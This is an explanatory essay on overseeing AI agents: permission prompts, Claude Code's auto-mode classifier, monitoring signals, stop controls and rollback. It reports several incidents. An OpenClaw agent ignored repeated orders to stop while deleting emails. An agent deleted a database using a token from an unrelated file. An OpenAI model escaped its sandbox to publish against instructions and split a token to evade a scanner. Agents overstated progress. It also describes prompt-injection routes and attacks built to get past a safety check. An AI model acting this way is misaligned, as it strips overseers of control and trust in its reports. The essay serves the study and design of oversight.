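The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. But in the two where people did better, sessions were short and bad requests were common, so reviewers had less time to tire and more reason to look. Real supervisors are closer to Anthropic's testers in this respect, because most of the requests they see are fine. The 13.6% is best read as a result for rare dangers among many routine prompts, not as a limit on human judgement.

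In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with Anthropic that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% that gets past the check, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch a second package before running its tests, and the second package steals data. He would rather set limits beforehand by keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

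*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, ran auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. The check missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never went through it. Anthropic later strengthened the system, in the summer, with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that wrote attacks designed to get past the check. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12% to 7%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also compares auto mode with other approval systems, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it isn't a replication of Anthropic's results.

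### What an automated check can judge

An automated approval check decides whether to allow an action, as a human reviewer would, but it uses different information. Anthropic explains that its classifier, the model that does the checking, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the agent has read, so instructions hidden in files and web pages don't reach it. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

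In the March tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

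One of Anthropic's examples resembles the desk order. A user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block that because the user never named the target. But Anthropic concedes that a classifier with no access to search results can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. For the invoice agent, a check of this design would receive an instruction to pay valid invoices and a request to attach one to an order. It would miss that the supplier's invoice had no order number on it, which an ordinary program that reads the invoice would detect.

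### Automated review as the default

Auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The change has since reached large organisations too. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, every interactive session in the terminal or VS Code editor in recent versions starts in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this for every plan, based on a check of the settings on 12 November. It lists three exceptions that still start in manual mode: runs without a user present, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit, and a configuration for American health-privacy rules. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works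 nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. They can also write rules that require a person's approval whenever an agent uses a given tool, and Anthropic says no mode approves these requests automatically. A firm can therefore let auto mode handle routine work and require human approval for a short list of actions.

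Rival products have moved in a similar direction, though not all in the same way. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has an Auto-review mode as well as a Full Access mode. In the injection test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex in Auto-review, but OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the result. As of May, the programming agent Devin asked users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The general-purpose agent Manus was among the products whose prompts gave no context at that time. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and largely opaque automated decisions.

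Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. In March it wrote that for anyone who already approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Although the company's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, this advice makes sense if high-stakes requests are few and the reviewer has time and reason to read each one.

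### Fewer requests, with the evidence attached

Suppose the invoice agent handles 50 invoices a day and asks permission for five actions on each: searching the orders, opening the delivery record, emailing a colleague, attaching the order and listing the payment. The finance manager then gets 250 prompts a day. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers typically spent 16 seconds on a short prompt and 33 seconds on the most informative version. At those speeds, she would spend over an hour a day on short prompts or more than two hours on the most informative ones, and she would probably stop reading them long before she finished.

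If the firm asks only about invoices without an order number, she might see three requests a day. She could spend five minutes on each and still finish in a quarter of the time.

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, however. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the actions that went too far, slightly more than the people who reviewed everything. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the prompts arrived, and then approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far and reached them. If a firm knows that an agent should never change a supplier's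 bank details, it should block the change rather than rely on a tired person to refuse it.

The requests that remain should be about something the reviewer can judge. The finance manager can't do much with a prompt asking to attach one reference number to another. She can decide whether the firm should pay for forty chairs against an order for desks. Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect and link every claim to the records behind it. For the chairs, it might read:

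> The firm pays only for goods it ordered and received. This invoice is for forty chairs and has no order number. The agent found an order for desks from the same supplier at nearly the same total, but found no delivery record for the chairs. Approving will attach the invoice to the desk order and add it to the next payment run.

The approver should be able to open the original invoice, the desk order and the warehouse's records with one click. The facts should come from those records, not from the agent's summary, and any missing evidence should be marked as missing. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to approve bad requests. They also found that a single sentence didn't help with violations that passed through several intermediate steps, so more complex cases may need the steps listed.

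The reviewer also needs more options than approve and reject. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If the manager only rejects the desk order, the agent may come back with an order for lamps. She should be able to tell it to stop guessing order numbers and ask whoever submitted the invoice. The software should not treat a run of approvals as a standing preference, since she may have been tired when she gave them.

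Her signature on the payment run is a different kind of approval because it covers a batch. Reviewing fifty tidy packets in a row would bring back the fatigue unless automatic checks and random sampling cut the number she has to open. Her approval should apply to the exact payees, amounts and bank accounts on her screen. If any of these changes after she signs, the payment software should require a new approval.

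Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to find out whether a reviewer still catches them. The firm could add a fake invoice to the queue every few weeks and block it in the payment software so that it can't be paid even if she approves it. A missed fake would be a reason to shorten the queue or give her a break. Mitchell and colleagues caution, though, that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results against the person it was meant to help.

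## Watching an agent at work and deciding when to step in

Once the finance manager has cut her permission prompts to three a day, the agent does most of its work without asking her. For that work she has to rely on monitoring, which means following the agent while it runs and stepping in if something goes wrong. Unlike an agent waiting for approval, a monitored agent carries on unless someone steps in, even while the manager is at lunch. Her silence therefore counts as consent, whether she was satisfied with what she saw or never looked.

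When an approver is away, work is delayed, but when a monitor is away, the agent keeps working and may make mistakes that nobody stops. Monitoring therefore suits work in which mistakes build up slowly enough for someone to notice, understand and act. A person has time to step in when an agent takes all day to process fifty invoices, but nine seconds was too short to stop the deletion at PocketOS.

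### How people supervise Claude Code

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a rare study of ordinary use. The company measured how often Claude Code users approved every action automatically and how often they interrupted a turn, the period from when Claude starts work to when it stops. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified the difficulty of the tasks and the reasons for each stop.

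People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped by itself to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

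In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements, which had little to do with a fault.

The data come from one company's product and mostly from software work, where people can run the result to see whether it works. At the time, Claude Code asked new users to approve every action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only be people changing a setting they disliked. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up after ten. The data also predate auto mode, which automatically checks actions that earlier users on full automatic approval let through.

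### Skilled supervision or patchy attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when it needs redirecting. The company takes this as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. But these users may instead have come to trust the agent and look at it only now and then.

The rise in interruptions doesn't settle the matter. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, while a user on automatic approval can object only by interrupting. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and experience changes neither habit. If automatic sessions then grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%, just as Anthropic found, without anyone becoming a better supervisor. (This assumes that both kinds of session have equally many turns.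 Anthropic didn't publish separate rates.)

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. That would be sensible only if those turns were going well, and the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a planted fault that made the checks fail, or code with a planted fault that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail but often missed the others, even though they felt highly confident. They either ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault or misread evidence that did. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person admitted to barely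 following a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". Others deliberately monitored less when little was at stake.

This was a small study of short tasks, but it suggests that each interpretation is right about a different kind of failure. People step in competently when an agent visibly breaks down or takes too long, but their attention lapses when the work looks fine, as the order for desks did.

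### When stepping in is worth the cost

A supervisor who notices something odd can weigh what she might save against what the interruption costs. Stepping in is worthwhile when

p × A > C

where p is the chance of harm given the warning signs, A is the loss she can still avoid by acting now, and C is the cost of interrupting.

Suppose the invoice agent attaches 2% of invoices to the wrong order. On one invoice, it searches the order system nine times, when two searches are usually enough. It makes long searches like this on 60% of the invoices it gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. Out of 1,000 invoices, that is 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. So of the 61 invoices with a long search, 12 are matched to the wrong order, or about 20%.

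Suppose also that a wrong payment costs the firm $600 in staff time and money it never recovers, and that the manager would catch half of the wrong matches at sign-off anyway. If looking now is sure to reveal a wrong match, catching it saves $300 on average. Looking takes ten minutes and delays the queue, which costs $15. For an invoice with the long search, p is 0.20, so the expected saving is $60 and she should step in. For an invoice without it, p is about 0.9% and the expected saving is less than $3, so she should let the agent continue. She breaks even when the chance of a wrong match is 5%.

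A includes only the losses she can still prevent. Once the money has left the firm, A falls to the amount a call to the bank might recover, even if she is now certain that the match was wrong.

A pause can prevent a larger loss when the fault affects more than one invoice. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has started misreading order numbers, which would spoil one invoice in ten. If it has, four of the 40 invoices left in the queue would go wrong at $300 each, so a pause is worth 0.05 × $1,200, or $60. If half an hour's delay costs $40, the supervisor should pause the agent. With only four invoices left, the pause is worth $6, so she can let the agent finish for the day and investigate afterward.

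These figures are invented, and few firms will know their own. A firm can estimate p by recording what it finds after each alarm. The loss from interrupting also depends on whether the supervisor corrects the agent midway or, as some developers prefer, restarts it.

### A model of when to take back control

The rule above treats each warning separately. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, consider what changes if one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it again.

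They use a Hawkes process, a mathematical description of events that come in clusters, as earthquakes and their aftershocks do. In their simulation, the expected rate of incidents at any moment is

rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × remaining effect of past incidents

Checking effort runs from 0 (no checking) to 1 (full checking). With no recent incidents, the simulated agent has 0.6 incidents per unit of time. If nobody checks, one incident raises the rate to about 1.1, and it falls to about 0.7 one unit of time later. Full checking keeps the rate at 0.6 but can't lower it further, because checking stops mistakes from spreading but doesn't prevent new ones.

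In the model, the supervisor either has a person direct the work with AI assistance and decide how hard to check, or lets the agent work alone. Human direction costs more than letting the agent work alone, checking adds to that cost, and each handover has its own cost. The model assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as it happens, and that checking changes how often incidents occur but not how bad each one is. She can control how quickly a handover is likely to happen but can't set its exact moment, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

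Under these assumptions, a cluster of incidents is a reason to take control and keep checking even after the work looks healthy again, because the raised risk takes time to fade. As time passes without an incident, the supervisor can check less and hand control back. How much human control is worthwhile depends on how strongly past incidents raise the risk of new ones. When the agent started in charge, the best policy that Yan and colleagues trained put a person in control 46% of the time. That share fell to 0.9% when past incidents had half the effect and rose to 74% when they had 1.5 times the effect. With higher handover fees, the policy was more likely to leave control where it started.

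In a simulation, the trained policy scored better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout, but the designers had assumed that checking works.

The researchers also tested whether real errors cluster in time, using records of coding agents from five software projects. They fitted two models, only one of which took past errors into account, to some of the sessions and used them to predict errors in 78 others. The model that used past errors predicted the timing of the 52 errors in those sessions better, by a factor of roughly 1.2 in likelihood per error. The evidence is thin, since only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one error, and on an earlier, smaller test set the improvement in timing could have been due to chance. The model that used past errors also did better on a second data set of 950 benchmark runs.

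Neither test measured whether human checking stops one error from leading to another. A difficult task could produce a run of errors even if none of them caused the next. Either way, a recent error is a reason for the finance manager to look more closely, but correcting it will prevent later errors only if it would have caused them.

### Which warning signs help

Supervisors often learn of a mistake long after it happens. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that visible signs typically appeared about ten steps after the decisive error. An automated monitor was right 82% of the time when it flagged a run as beyond saving, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. In the 47 failed runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and seven runs never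 showed an explicit sign of failure. By the time harm looks likely, supervisors may have missed the chance to prevent much of it.

Run length is the easiest sign to measure. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs by two agents took around 20 more steps than successful ones, and a third agent's took 49 more. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the relationship reverses depending on whether researchers hold the agent or the task's difficulty constant, and advises against using length alone. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), agents that kept submitting wrong answers tended to have shorter runs. An alarm for long runs will therefore catch a stuck agent but may miss one that quickly submits a wrong answer. The manager should also worry if the invoice agent clears an invoice with no order number as fast as all the others.

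Repeated failures are a more specific warning sign. A simple detector in *Confident and Wrong* looked for the same three commands repeated at least three times. It found every task on which one model never submitted an answer, and raised no false alarms on two other models. A similar rule in *CURA* (2026) wrongly flagged legitimate repetition, such as formatting table cells one at a time, as a loop. It also missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to another. The invoice agent repeats the same steps all day, so its alarm should count repeats within each invoice.

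Agents change their plans so often that an alarm for every change would be useless. The changes that matter are those that drop a check or loosen the goal, as when "find the order the supplier quoted" becomes "find an order that fits". How an agent begins can also be informative. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that coding agents that gathered context before editing succeeded more often, and a monitor can check the first ten steps for this.

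Cost rises mostly with run time, but rising cost during a run of normal length can also be a sign that an agent has started many helpers at once or keeps calling a paid service. The case for watching an agent's first use of a tool rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The agent has no record of work with that tool, and a supervisor can spot the first use before its consequences appear. At PocketOS, the agent's use of a token from an unrelated file could have served as such a warning if it had triggered an automatic pause.

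### A few signals instead of the whole log

Agents can record more than a supervisor can easily read, especially while they are still working. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words.

In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, a researcher used a plot to check the work of an agent that had to work out from video when a fly's legs were on the ground. The plot showed the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, he could see at a glance, without reading any of the agent's steps, that something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if an error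 shifted every label by one video frame.

Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, similarly argues that control means having "signals good enough to act on", not access to every detail. A short list of signals for the invoice agent might look like this, though the firm would adjust the thresholds as it learned which alarms mattered.

| Signal | Alarm | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
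| Repeated searches | More than five on one invoice | No matching order exists |
| Unusual speed | No order number, but cleared as fast as the rest | The agent guessed |
| Cost | Twice the usual spending per invoice | Retries or extra helpers |
| New tool | Any tool the agent hasn't used before | Work outside its record, so pause automatically |
| Goods invoiced and goods received | An item on the payment list has no warehouse receipt | Wrong order, or goods not delivered |

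The last row, like the plot of the fly's legs, compares two things that should agree. It would catch the chairs even if the agent found the desk order with one quick search.

A shorter display can also make people too confident in an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned an agent's record to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

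### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also point out a problem itself. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 13% of cases it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Such questions can reach a supervisor in time to prevent a mistake, even if she isn't watching. Anthropic calls them an important kind of oversight, but concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

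They depend, however, on the agent recognising when it is unsure. In one set of instructions from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how unclear the request is from 0 to 1, and must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The invoice agent finds an order from the right supplier at nearly the right total, scores the request 0.1 and attaches the invoice without asking. If the threshold were lowered to 0.1, the agent would ask in this case, but it would also ask about many ordinary invoices and bring back the approval fatigue.

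Confident mistakes like this are common enough to matter. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted success on 77%. Asking agents to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was meant to improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions for placing pieces. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in fewer than one turn in ten, too rarely to show that it was singling out the ambiguous instructions.

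Supervisors also can't rely much on an agent's report that its work is finished. In *CURA*, such reports were correct 81% of the time overall, and less often on long runs.

For known dangers, the firm should therefore have the agent ask whenever a specific condition is met, such as a missing order number, however confident the agent is. For everything else, the manager can let the agent raise its own doubts, and she can use her test set of old invoices to check whether it does.

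## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Suppose the finance manager notices one afternoon that the invoice agent has been misreading order numbers, and she closes its chat window. That ends the conversation but doesn't stop work already handed to others. Overnight, the bank will still carry out the payment run she signed that morning, including two payments based on wrong matches. A second agent, which the invoice agent asked to chase missing documents, will also keep emailing her colleagues.

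### Five ways to step in

A supervisor can pause an agent, redirect it, halt it, withdraw its access or roll back its work. Each of these actions leaves something behind, and a button marked "Stop" may only pause the agent.

| Intervention | What it does | What it leaves in the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent at its current step so that it can resume | The overnight payments, the helper and the faulty plan |
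| Redirect | Gives the agent new instructions while it works | Everything it did under the old ones |
| Halt | Ends its activity, including actions it has started, scheduled or passed on | Sent emails, wrong matches on record and working passwords |
| Withdraw access | Cancels the accounts and passwords it uses | Requests that other systems have already accepted, and any helper with its own login |
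| Rollback | Restores the state before an action | The fault, so the agent can do the same thing again |

The manager needs to use several of these in the right order. If she takes the wrong entries off the payment list while the agent is running, it may find two unlisted invoices and add them again. She should first halt the agent and its helper, then recall the payment run, then repair the records. If she can't tell whether the halt worked, she should withdraw access too. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI systems, Perez (2026) classes revoking a system's identity and authorisations as a "hard" stop. Its advantage is that other systems enforce it, whatever the agent does with the messages it receives.

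### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, found that sending an agent a message may not be enough to control it. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. According to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she had told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and to take no action until she said so.

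The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the earlier part of the conversation, a step called compaction. The shortened version omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning the programs running on the machine. (The accountancy body ICAEW, in *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), writes that she switched the Mac off, but her own message is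 better evidence.)

The agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but the promise was also just text in a conversation, so another compaction could drop it too. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to ICAEW. Her test had been too small to trigger the compaction that caused the trouble, but that doesn't explain why three orders to stop had no effect.

### What a working halt needs

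Yue could message the agent from her phone but couldn't reach the control that stopped it. A chat message stops an agent reliably only if the software around the model intercepts the message, as OpenClaw does for certain phrases. In the version numbered 24 February, a day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". These two match what she typed, though her name isn't in the release notes. The software still looks for a message that consists of the phrase alone, so "Stop don't do anything" might reach the model as ordinary text. Someone in a hurry shouldn't have to guess the right words, and a stop button on the phone would avoid that.

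Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found none for four agents that run without a person involved (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). They didn't test the products, so some of the four may have undocumented controls, and some of the documented controls may work badly. They also found that some business platforms only let users stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager on such a platform has to shut down her colleagues' agents to stop her own, so she will probably wait until she is sure she needs to.

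She also needs the right to press the button without asking anyone. Yue had that right because she owned the machine and the inbox. In a firm, the IT department may be in charge of the button, and a manager who has to file a request at three o'clock may get her answer after the bank has paid. The firm can let her stop the agent first and explain afterwards.

Authority to stop an agent achieves little without a working control. Perez had two language models from different companies code incidents from the AI Incident Database, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where somebody could have stopped a deepfake or a biased scoring system but didn't, usually nobody had clear authority to do so. With agents, the technical means were usually missing. The 80% is a poor guide to how often stop controls fail, because the database covers many kinds of AI harm and a stop that works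 early may leave no incident to report.

A halt also has to cover the agent's helpers and scheduled jobs. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five helpers active at once, and those can start more helpers, down to five levels. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the agent's current work, its queue and all its active helpers. If a program sends an ordinary abort request without naming a particular run, the helpers keep running. If some helpers fail to stop, OpenClaw reports an error with the number stopped and the number remaining, which is more useful to a supervisor than a message reading "Stopped".

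In the current version of OpenClaw, killing the processes, as Yue did, doesn't necessarily stop the work for good. When the central program restarts, helpers that were recently at work resume without a new prompt, even after a hard kill. OpenClaw doesn't resume old runs, and it stops resuming a helper that needs repeated recovery within a short time. Automatic resumption is convenient after a power cut, but a supervisor who killed everything as a last resort would set the same helpers going again when she restarted the program. To prevent this, she would have to cancel the helpers' tasks as well as kill the programs.

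Finally, the agent needs a safe state to stop in. Perez writes that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. Office work has milder versions of this problem. Suppose the invoice agent corrects an entry by deleting it and then adding a new one. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the supplier drops off the list and doesn't get paid. A better control would let the agent finish or reverse the current invoice before stopping. The manager should still have a second control that stops the agent immediately, in case the current invoice is the problem.

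### Toyota's cord

The best-known system for letting ordinary workers stop a process is used in Toyota's car plants. Any assembly worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that runs alongside the line, or press a button in plants that have replaced the cord. This sounds a signal and lights up the worker's station on an overhead board called the andon. The line keeps moving while a team leader walks over. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the station, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise the line stops at that point, by which time the workers at the other stations have finished their own steps.

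Much of this carries over to agents. The person who sees the fault can act on it without knowing the cause or asking a manager. Somebody comes to help, so a pull starts an investigation as well as a delay. The plant has also chosen a safe stopping point in advance. At the firm with the invoice agent, a warehouse clerk who gets a strange email about forty chairs could pause the agent, and the finance manager would have a few minutes to look before the pause became a full halt.

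The comparison fails partly because agents can act much faster. A car spends about a minute at each station, long enough for someone to walk over, while the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. A car with a badly fitted door also stays in the building, where another worker can refit it, whereas an email leaves the firm as soon as the agent sends it. And everyone can see when an assembly line has stopped, which isn't true of an agent with helpers on other machines.

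People may not use a stop control even when it is plain, visible and open to anyone. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station before dawn on 27 February 2026 and caught his shirt in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. Factory workers pull the cord often, for small things, and expect a team leader to thank them or at least not to mind. A clerk who has never paused an agent, and who thinks she may be blamed for a late payment run, is more like the riders than the factory workers. The firm could have each employee stop the agent once as a drill, which would also show whether the control works from their desks.

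### What rollback can restore

Once the agent has stopped, the manager has to deal with what it has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course midway, separates two things she might want to restore, the agent's context and the state of the world. It treats the context, which is the text the agent is working from, as always reversible because software can cut it back to an earlier point. The state of the world is only partly reversible.

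Restoring the agent's conversation without also restoring the payment list can make matters worse. If the manager rewinds the conversation to noon, the agent loses its record of the entries it added at one o'clock, but the entries stay on the list, and the agent may add them again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of such duplicates after a restart, and of old permissions becoming active again, as when an approval the manager gave for one payment lets another through. The usual protection is to give each action a unique reference, so that the payment software can recognize a repeated request and refuse it.

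When an action can't be undone, the firm can compensate for it by taking a new action that offsets it. The firm can't take money back from a supplier's account, but it can ask for a refund or deduct the sum from the next invoice. It can send a correction after a wrong email, though some people will have acted on the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the standard method, borrowed from databases, of pairing each step with another that reverses it. It acknowledges that some steps can't be reversed this way, and that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others. For example, if the helper has already told the warehouse that the desk order is settled, removing the wrong match from the payment list leaves the warehouse with a false record.

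Few researchers have built any of this. Only 27 of the 435 works coded for *Always-On Agents* offered any rollback mechanism. The count covers publications, so commercial products may do better or worse.

Before she approves an action, the manager would also like to know how she could reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a system that works out the recovery steps in advance, from a formal description of how actions and records relate, and displays them for inspection before anyone approves. For an entry on the payment list, that might read "remove before the run at 6 pm; after that, request a refund from the supplier". An entry with no recovery steps would deserve a much closer look. Staff still need to rehearse the steps, because they can depend on a backup that nobody has opened for a year. The firm could deliberately corrupt a copy of yesterday's payment list and time how long the staff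 take to restore it.

### Holding actions back

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU's AI Act, legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that people can rely much on stopping agents and undoing their actions. They argue that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works by itself in unfamiliar situations. Rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. The Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, and they call it naive to assume, as the Act does, that people can follow an agent in real time and that halting or reversing it is feasible.

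Much of this argument is right. A designer wouldn't have listed Yue's emergency, and warning signs often appear only after the decisive mistake. But the argument is strongest against agents whose actions take effect at once, and a deployer can often prevent that with a delay or staged execution. With a delay, the software waits a set time before carrying out an action. Railway now waits 48 hours before every deletion. In staged execution, the agent works in a holding area, and nothing leaves until a check has passed.

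*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages an agent's actions by grouping them into a transaction, a batch that either takes effect as a whole or not at all. Changes to local files and data go ahead, with a recovery point in case they need to be undone. The system holds emails, payments and other outside effects until it releases the batch. It does so only if the batch fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy, if the outside effects are still on hold, and if the local changes can still be undone. Otherwise, the system discards the local changes and sends nothing. The system treats an email that has already gone out as something to compensate for, since it can't be undone.

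This partly answers the objection about unforeseen events. The firm can't predict why its agent will someday send a wrong email, but it knows that nobody can unsend one, so it can hold all outgoing emails for an hour.

Holding actions back helps only if someone finds the error during the wait. In the earlier case, an agent emailed the wrong file to 180 people, at 30 an hour, before anyone complained. With a two-hour hold, the first email would leave two hours later, so the first complaint would also come two hours later, after the same 180 emails had gone out. The hold would have stopped only the 60 still waiting. If the manager looked through the waiting emails once an hour, she would find the wrong file before any of them left. The hold therefore has to last longer than the gap between her checks, even when that gap includes her lunch break or, for a payment run, the weekend.

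Staging also slows the work, and some tasks can't wait. If the agent needs a missing document, for example, nobody can reply until its request is sent. For such emails, the firm might accept the risk and rely on a daily cap.

### OpenAI's pause, and who may restart

A deployer may also have to stop a whole deployment. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company did this with a model built to work alone for very long periods. A small number of people inside the company were using it under monitoring.

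In one case the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and published its entry. In another case a scanner spotted a password-like token and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and put them back together when the program ran.

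OpenAI closed the public entry quickly, but other contestants had already read about its method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during an evaluation by another company.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, addressing the failure behind the loss of Yue's inbox. It added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and says it has seen no serious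 circumvention in the several weeks since.

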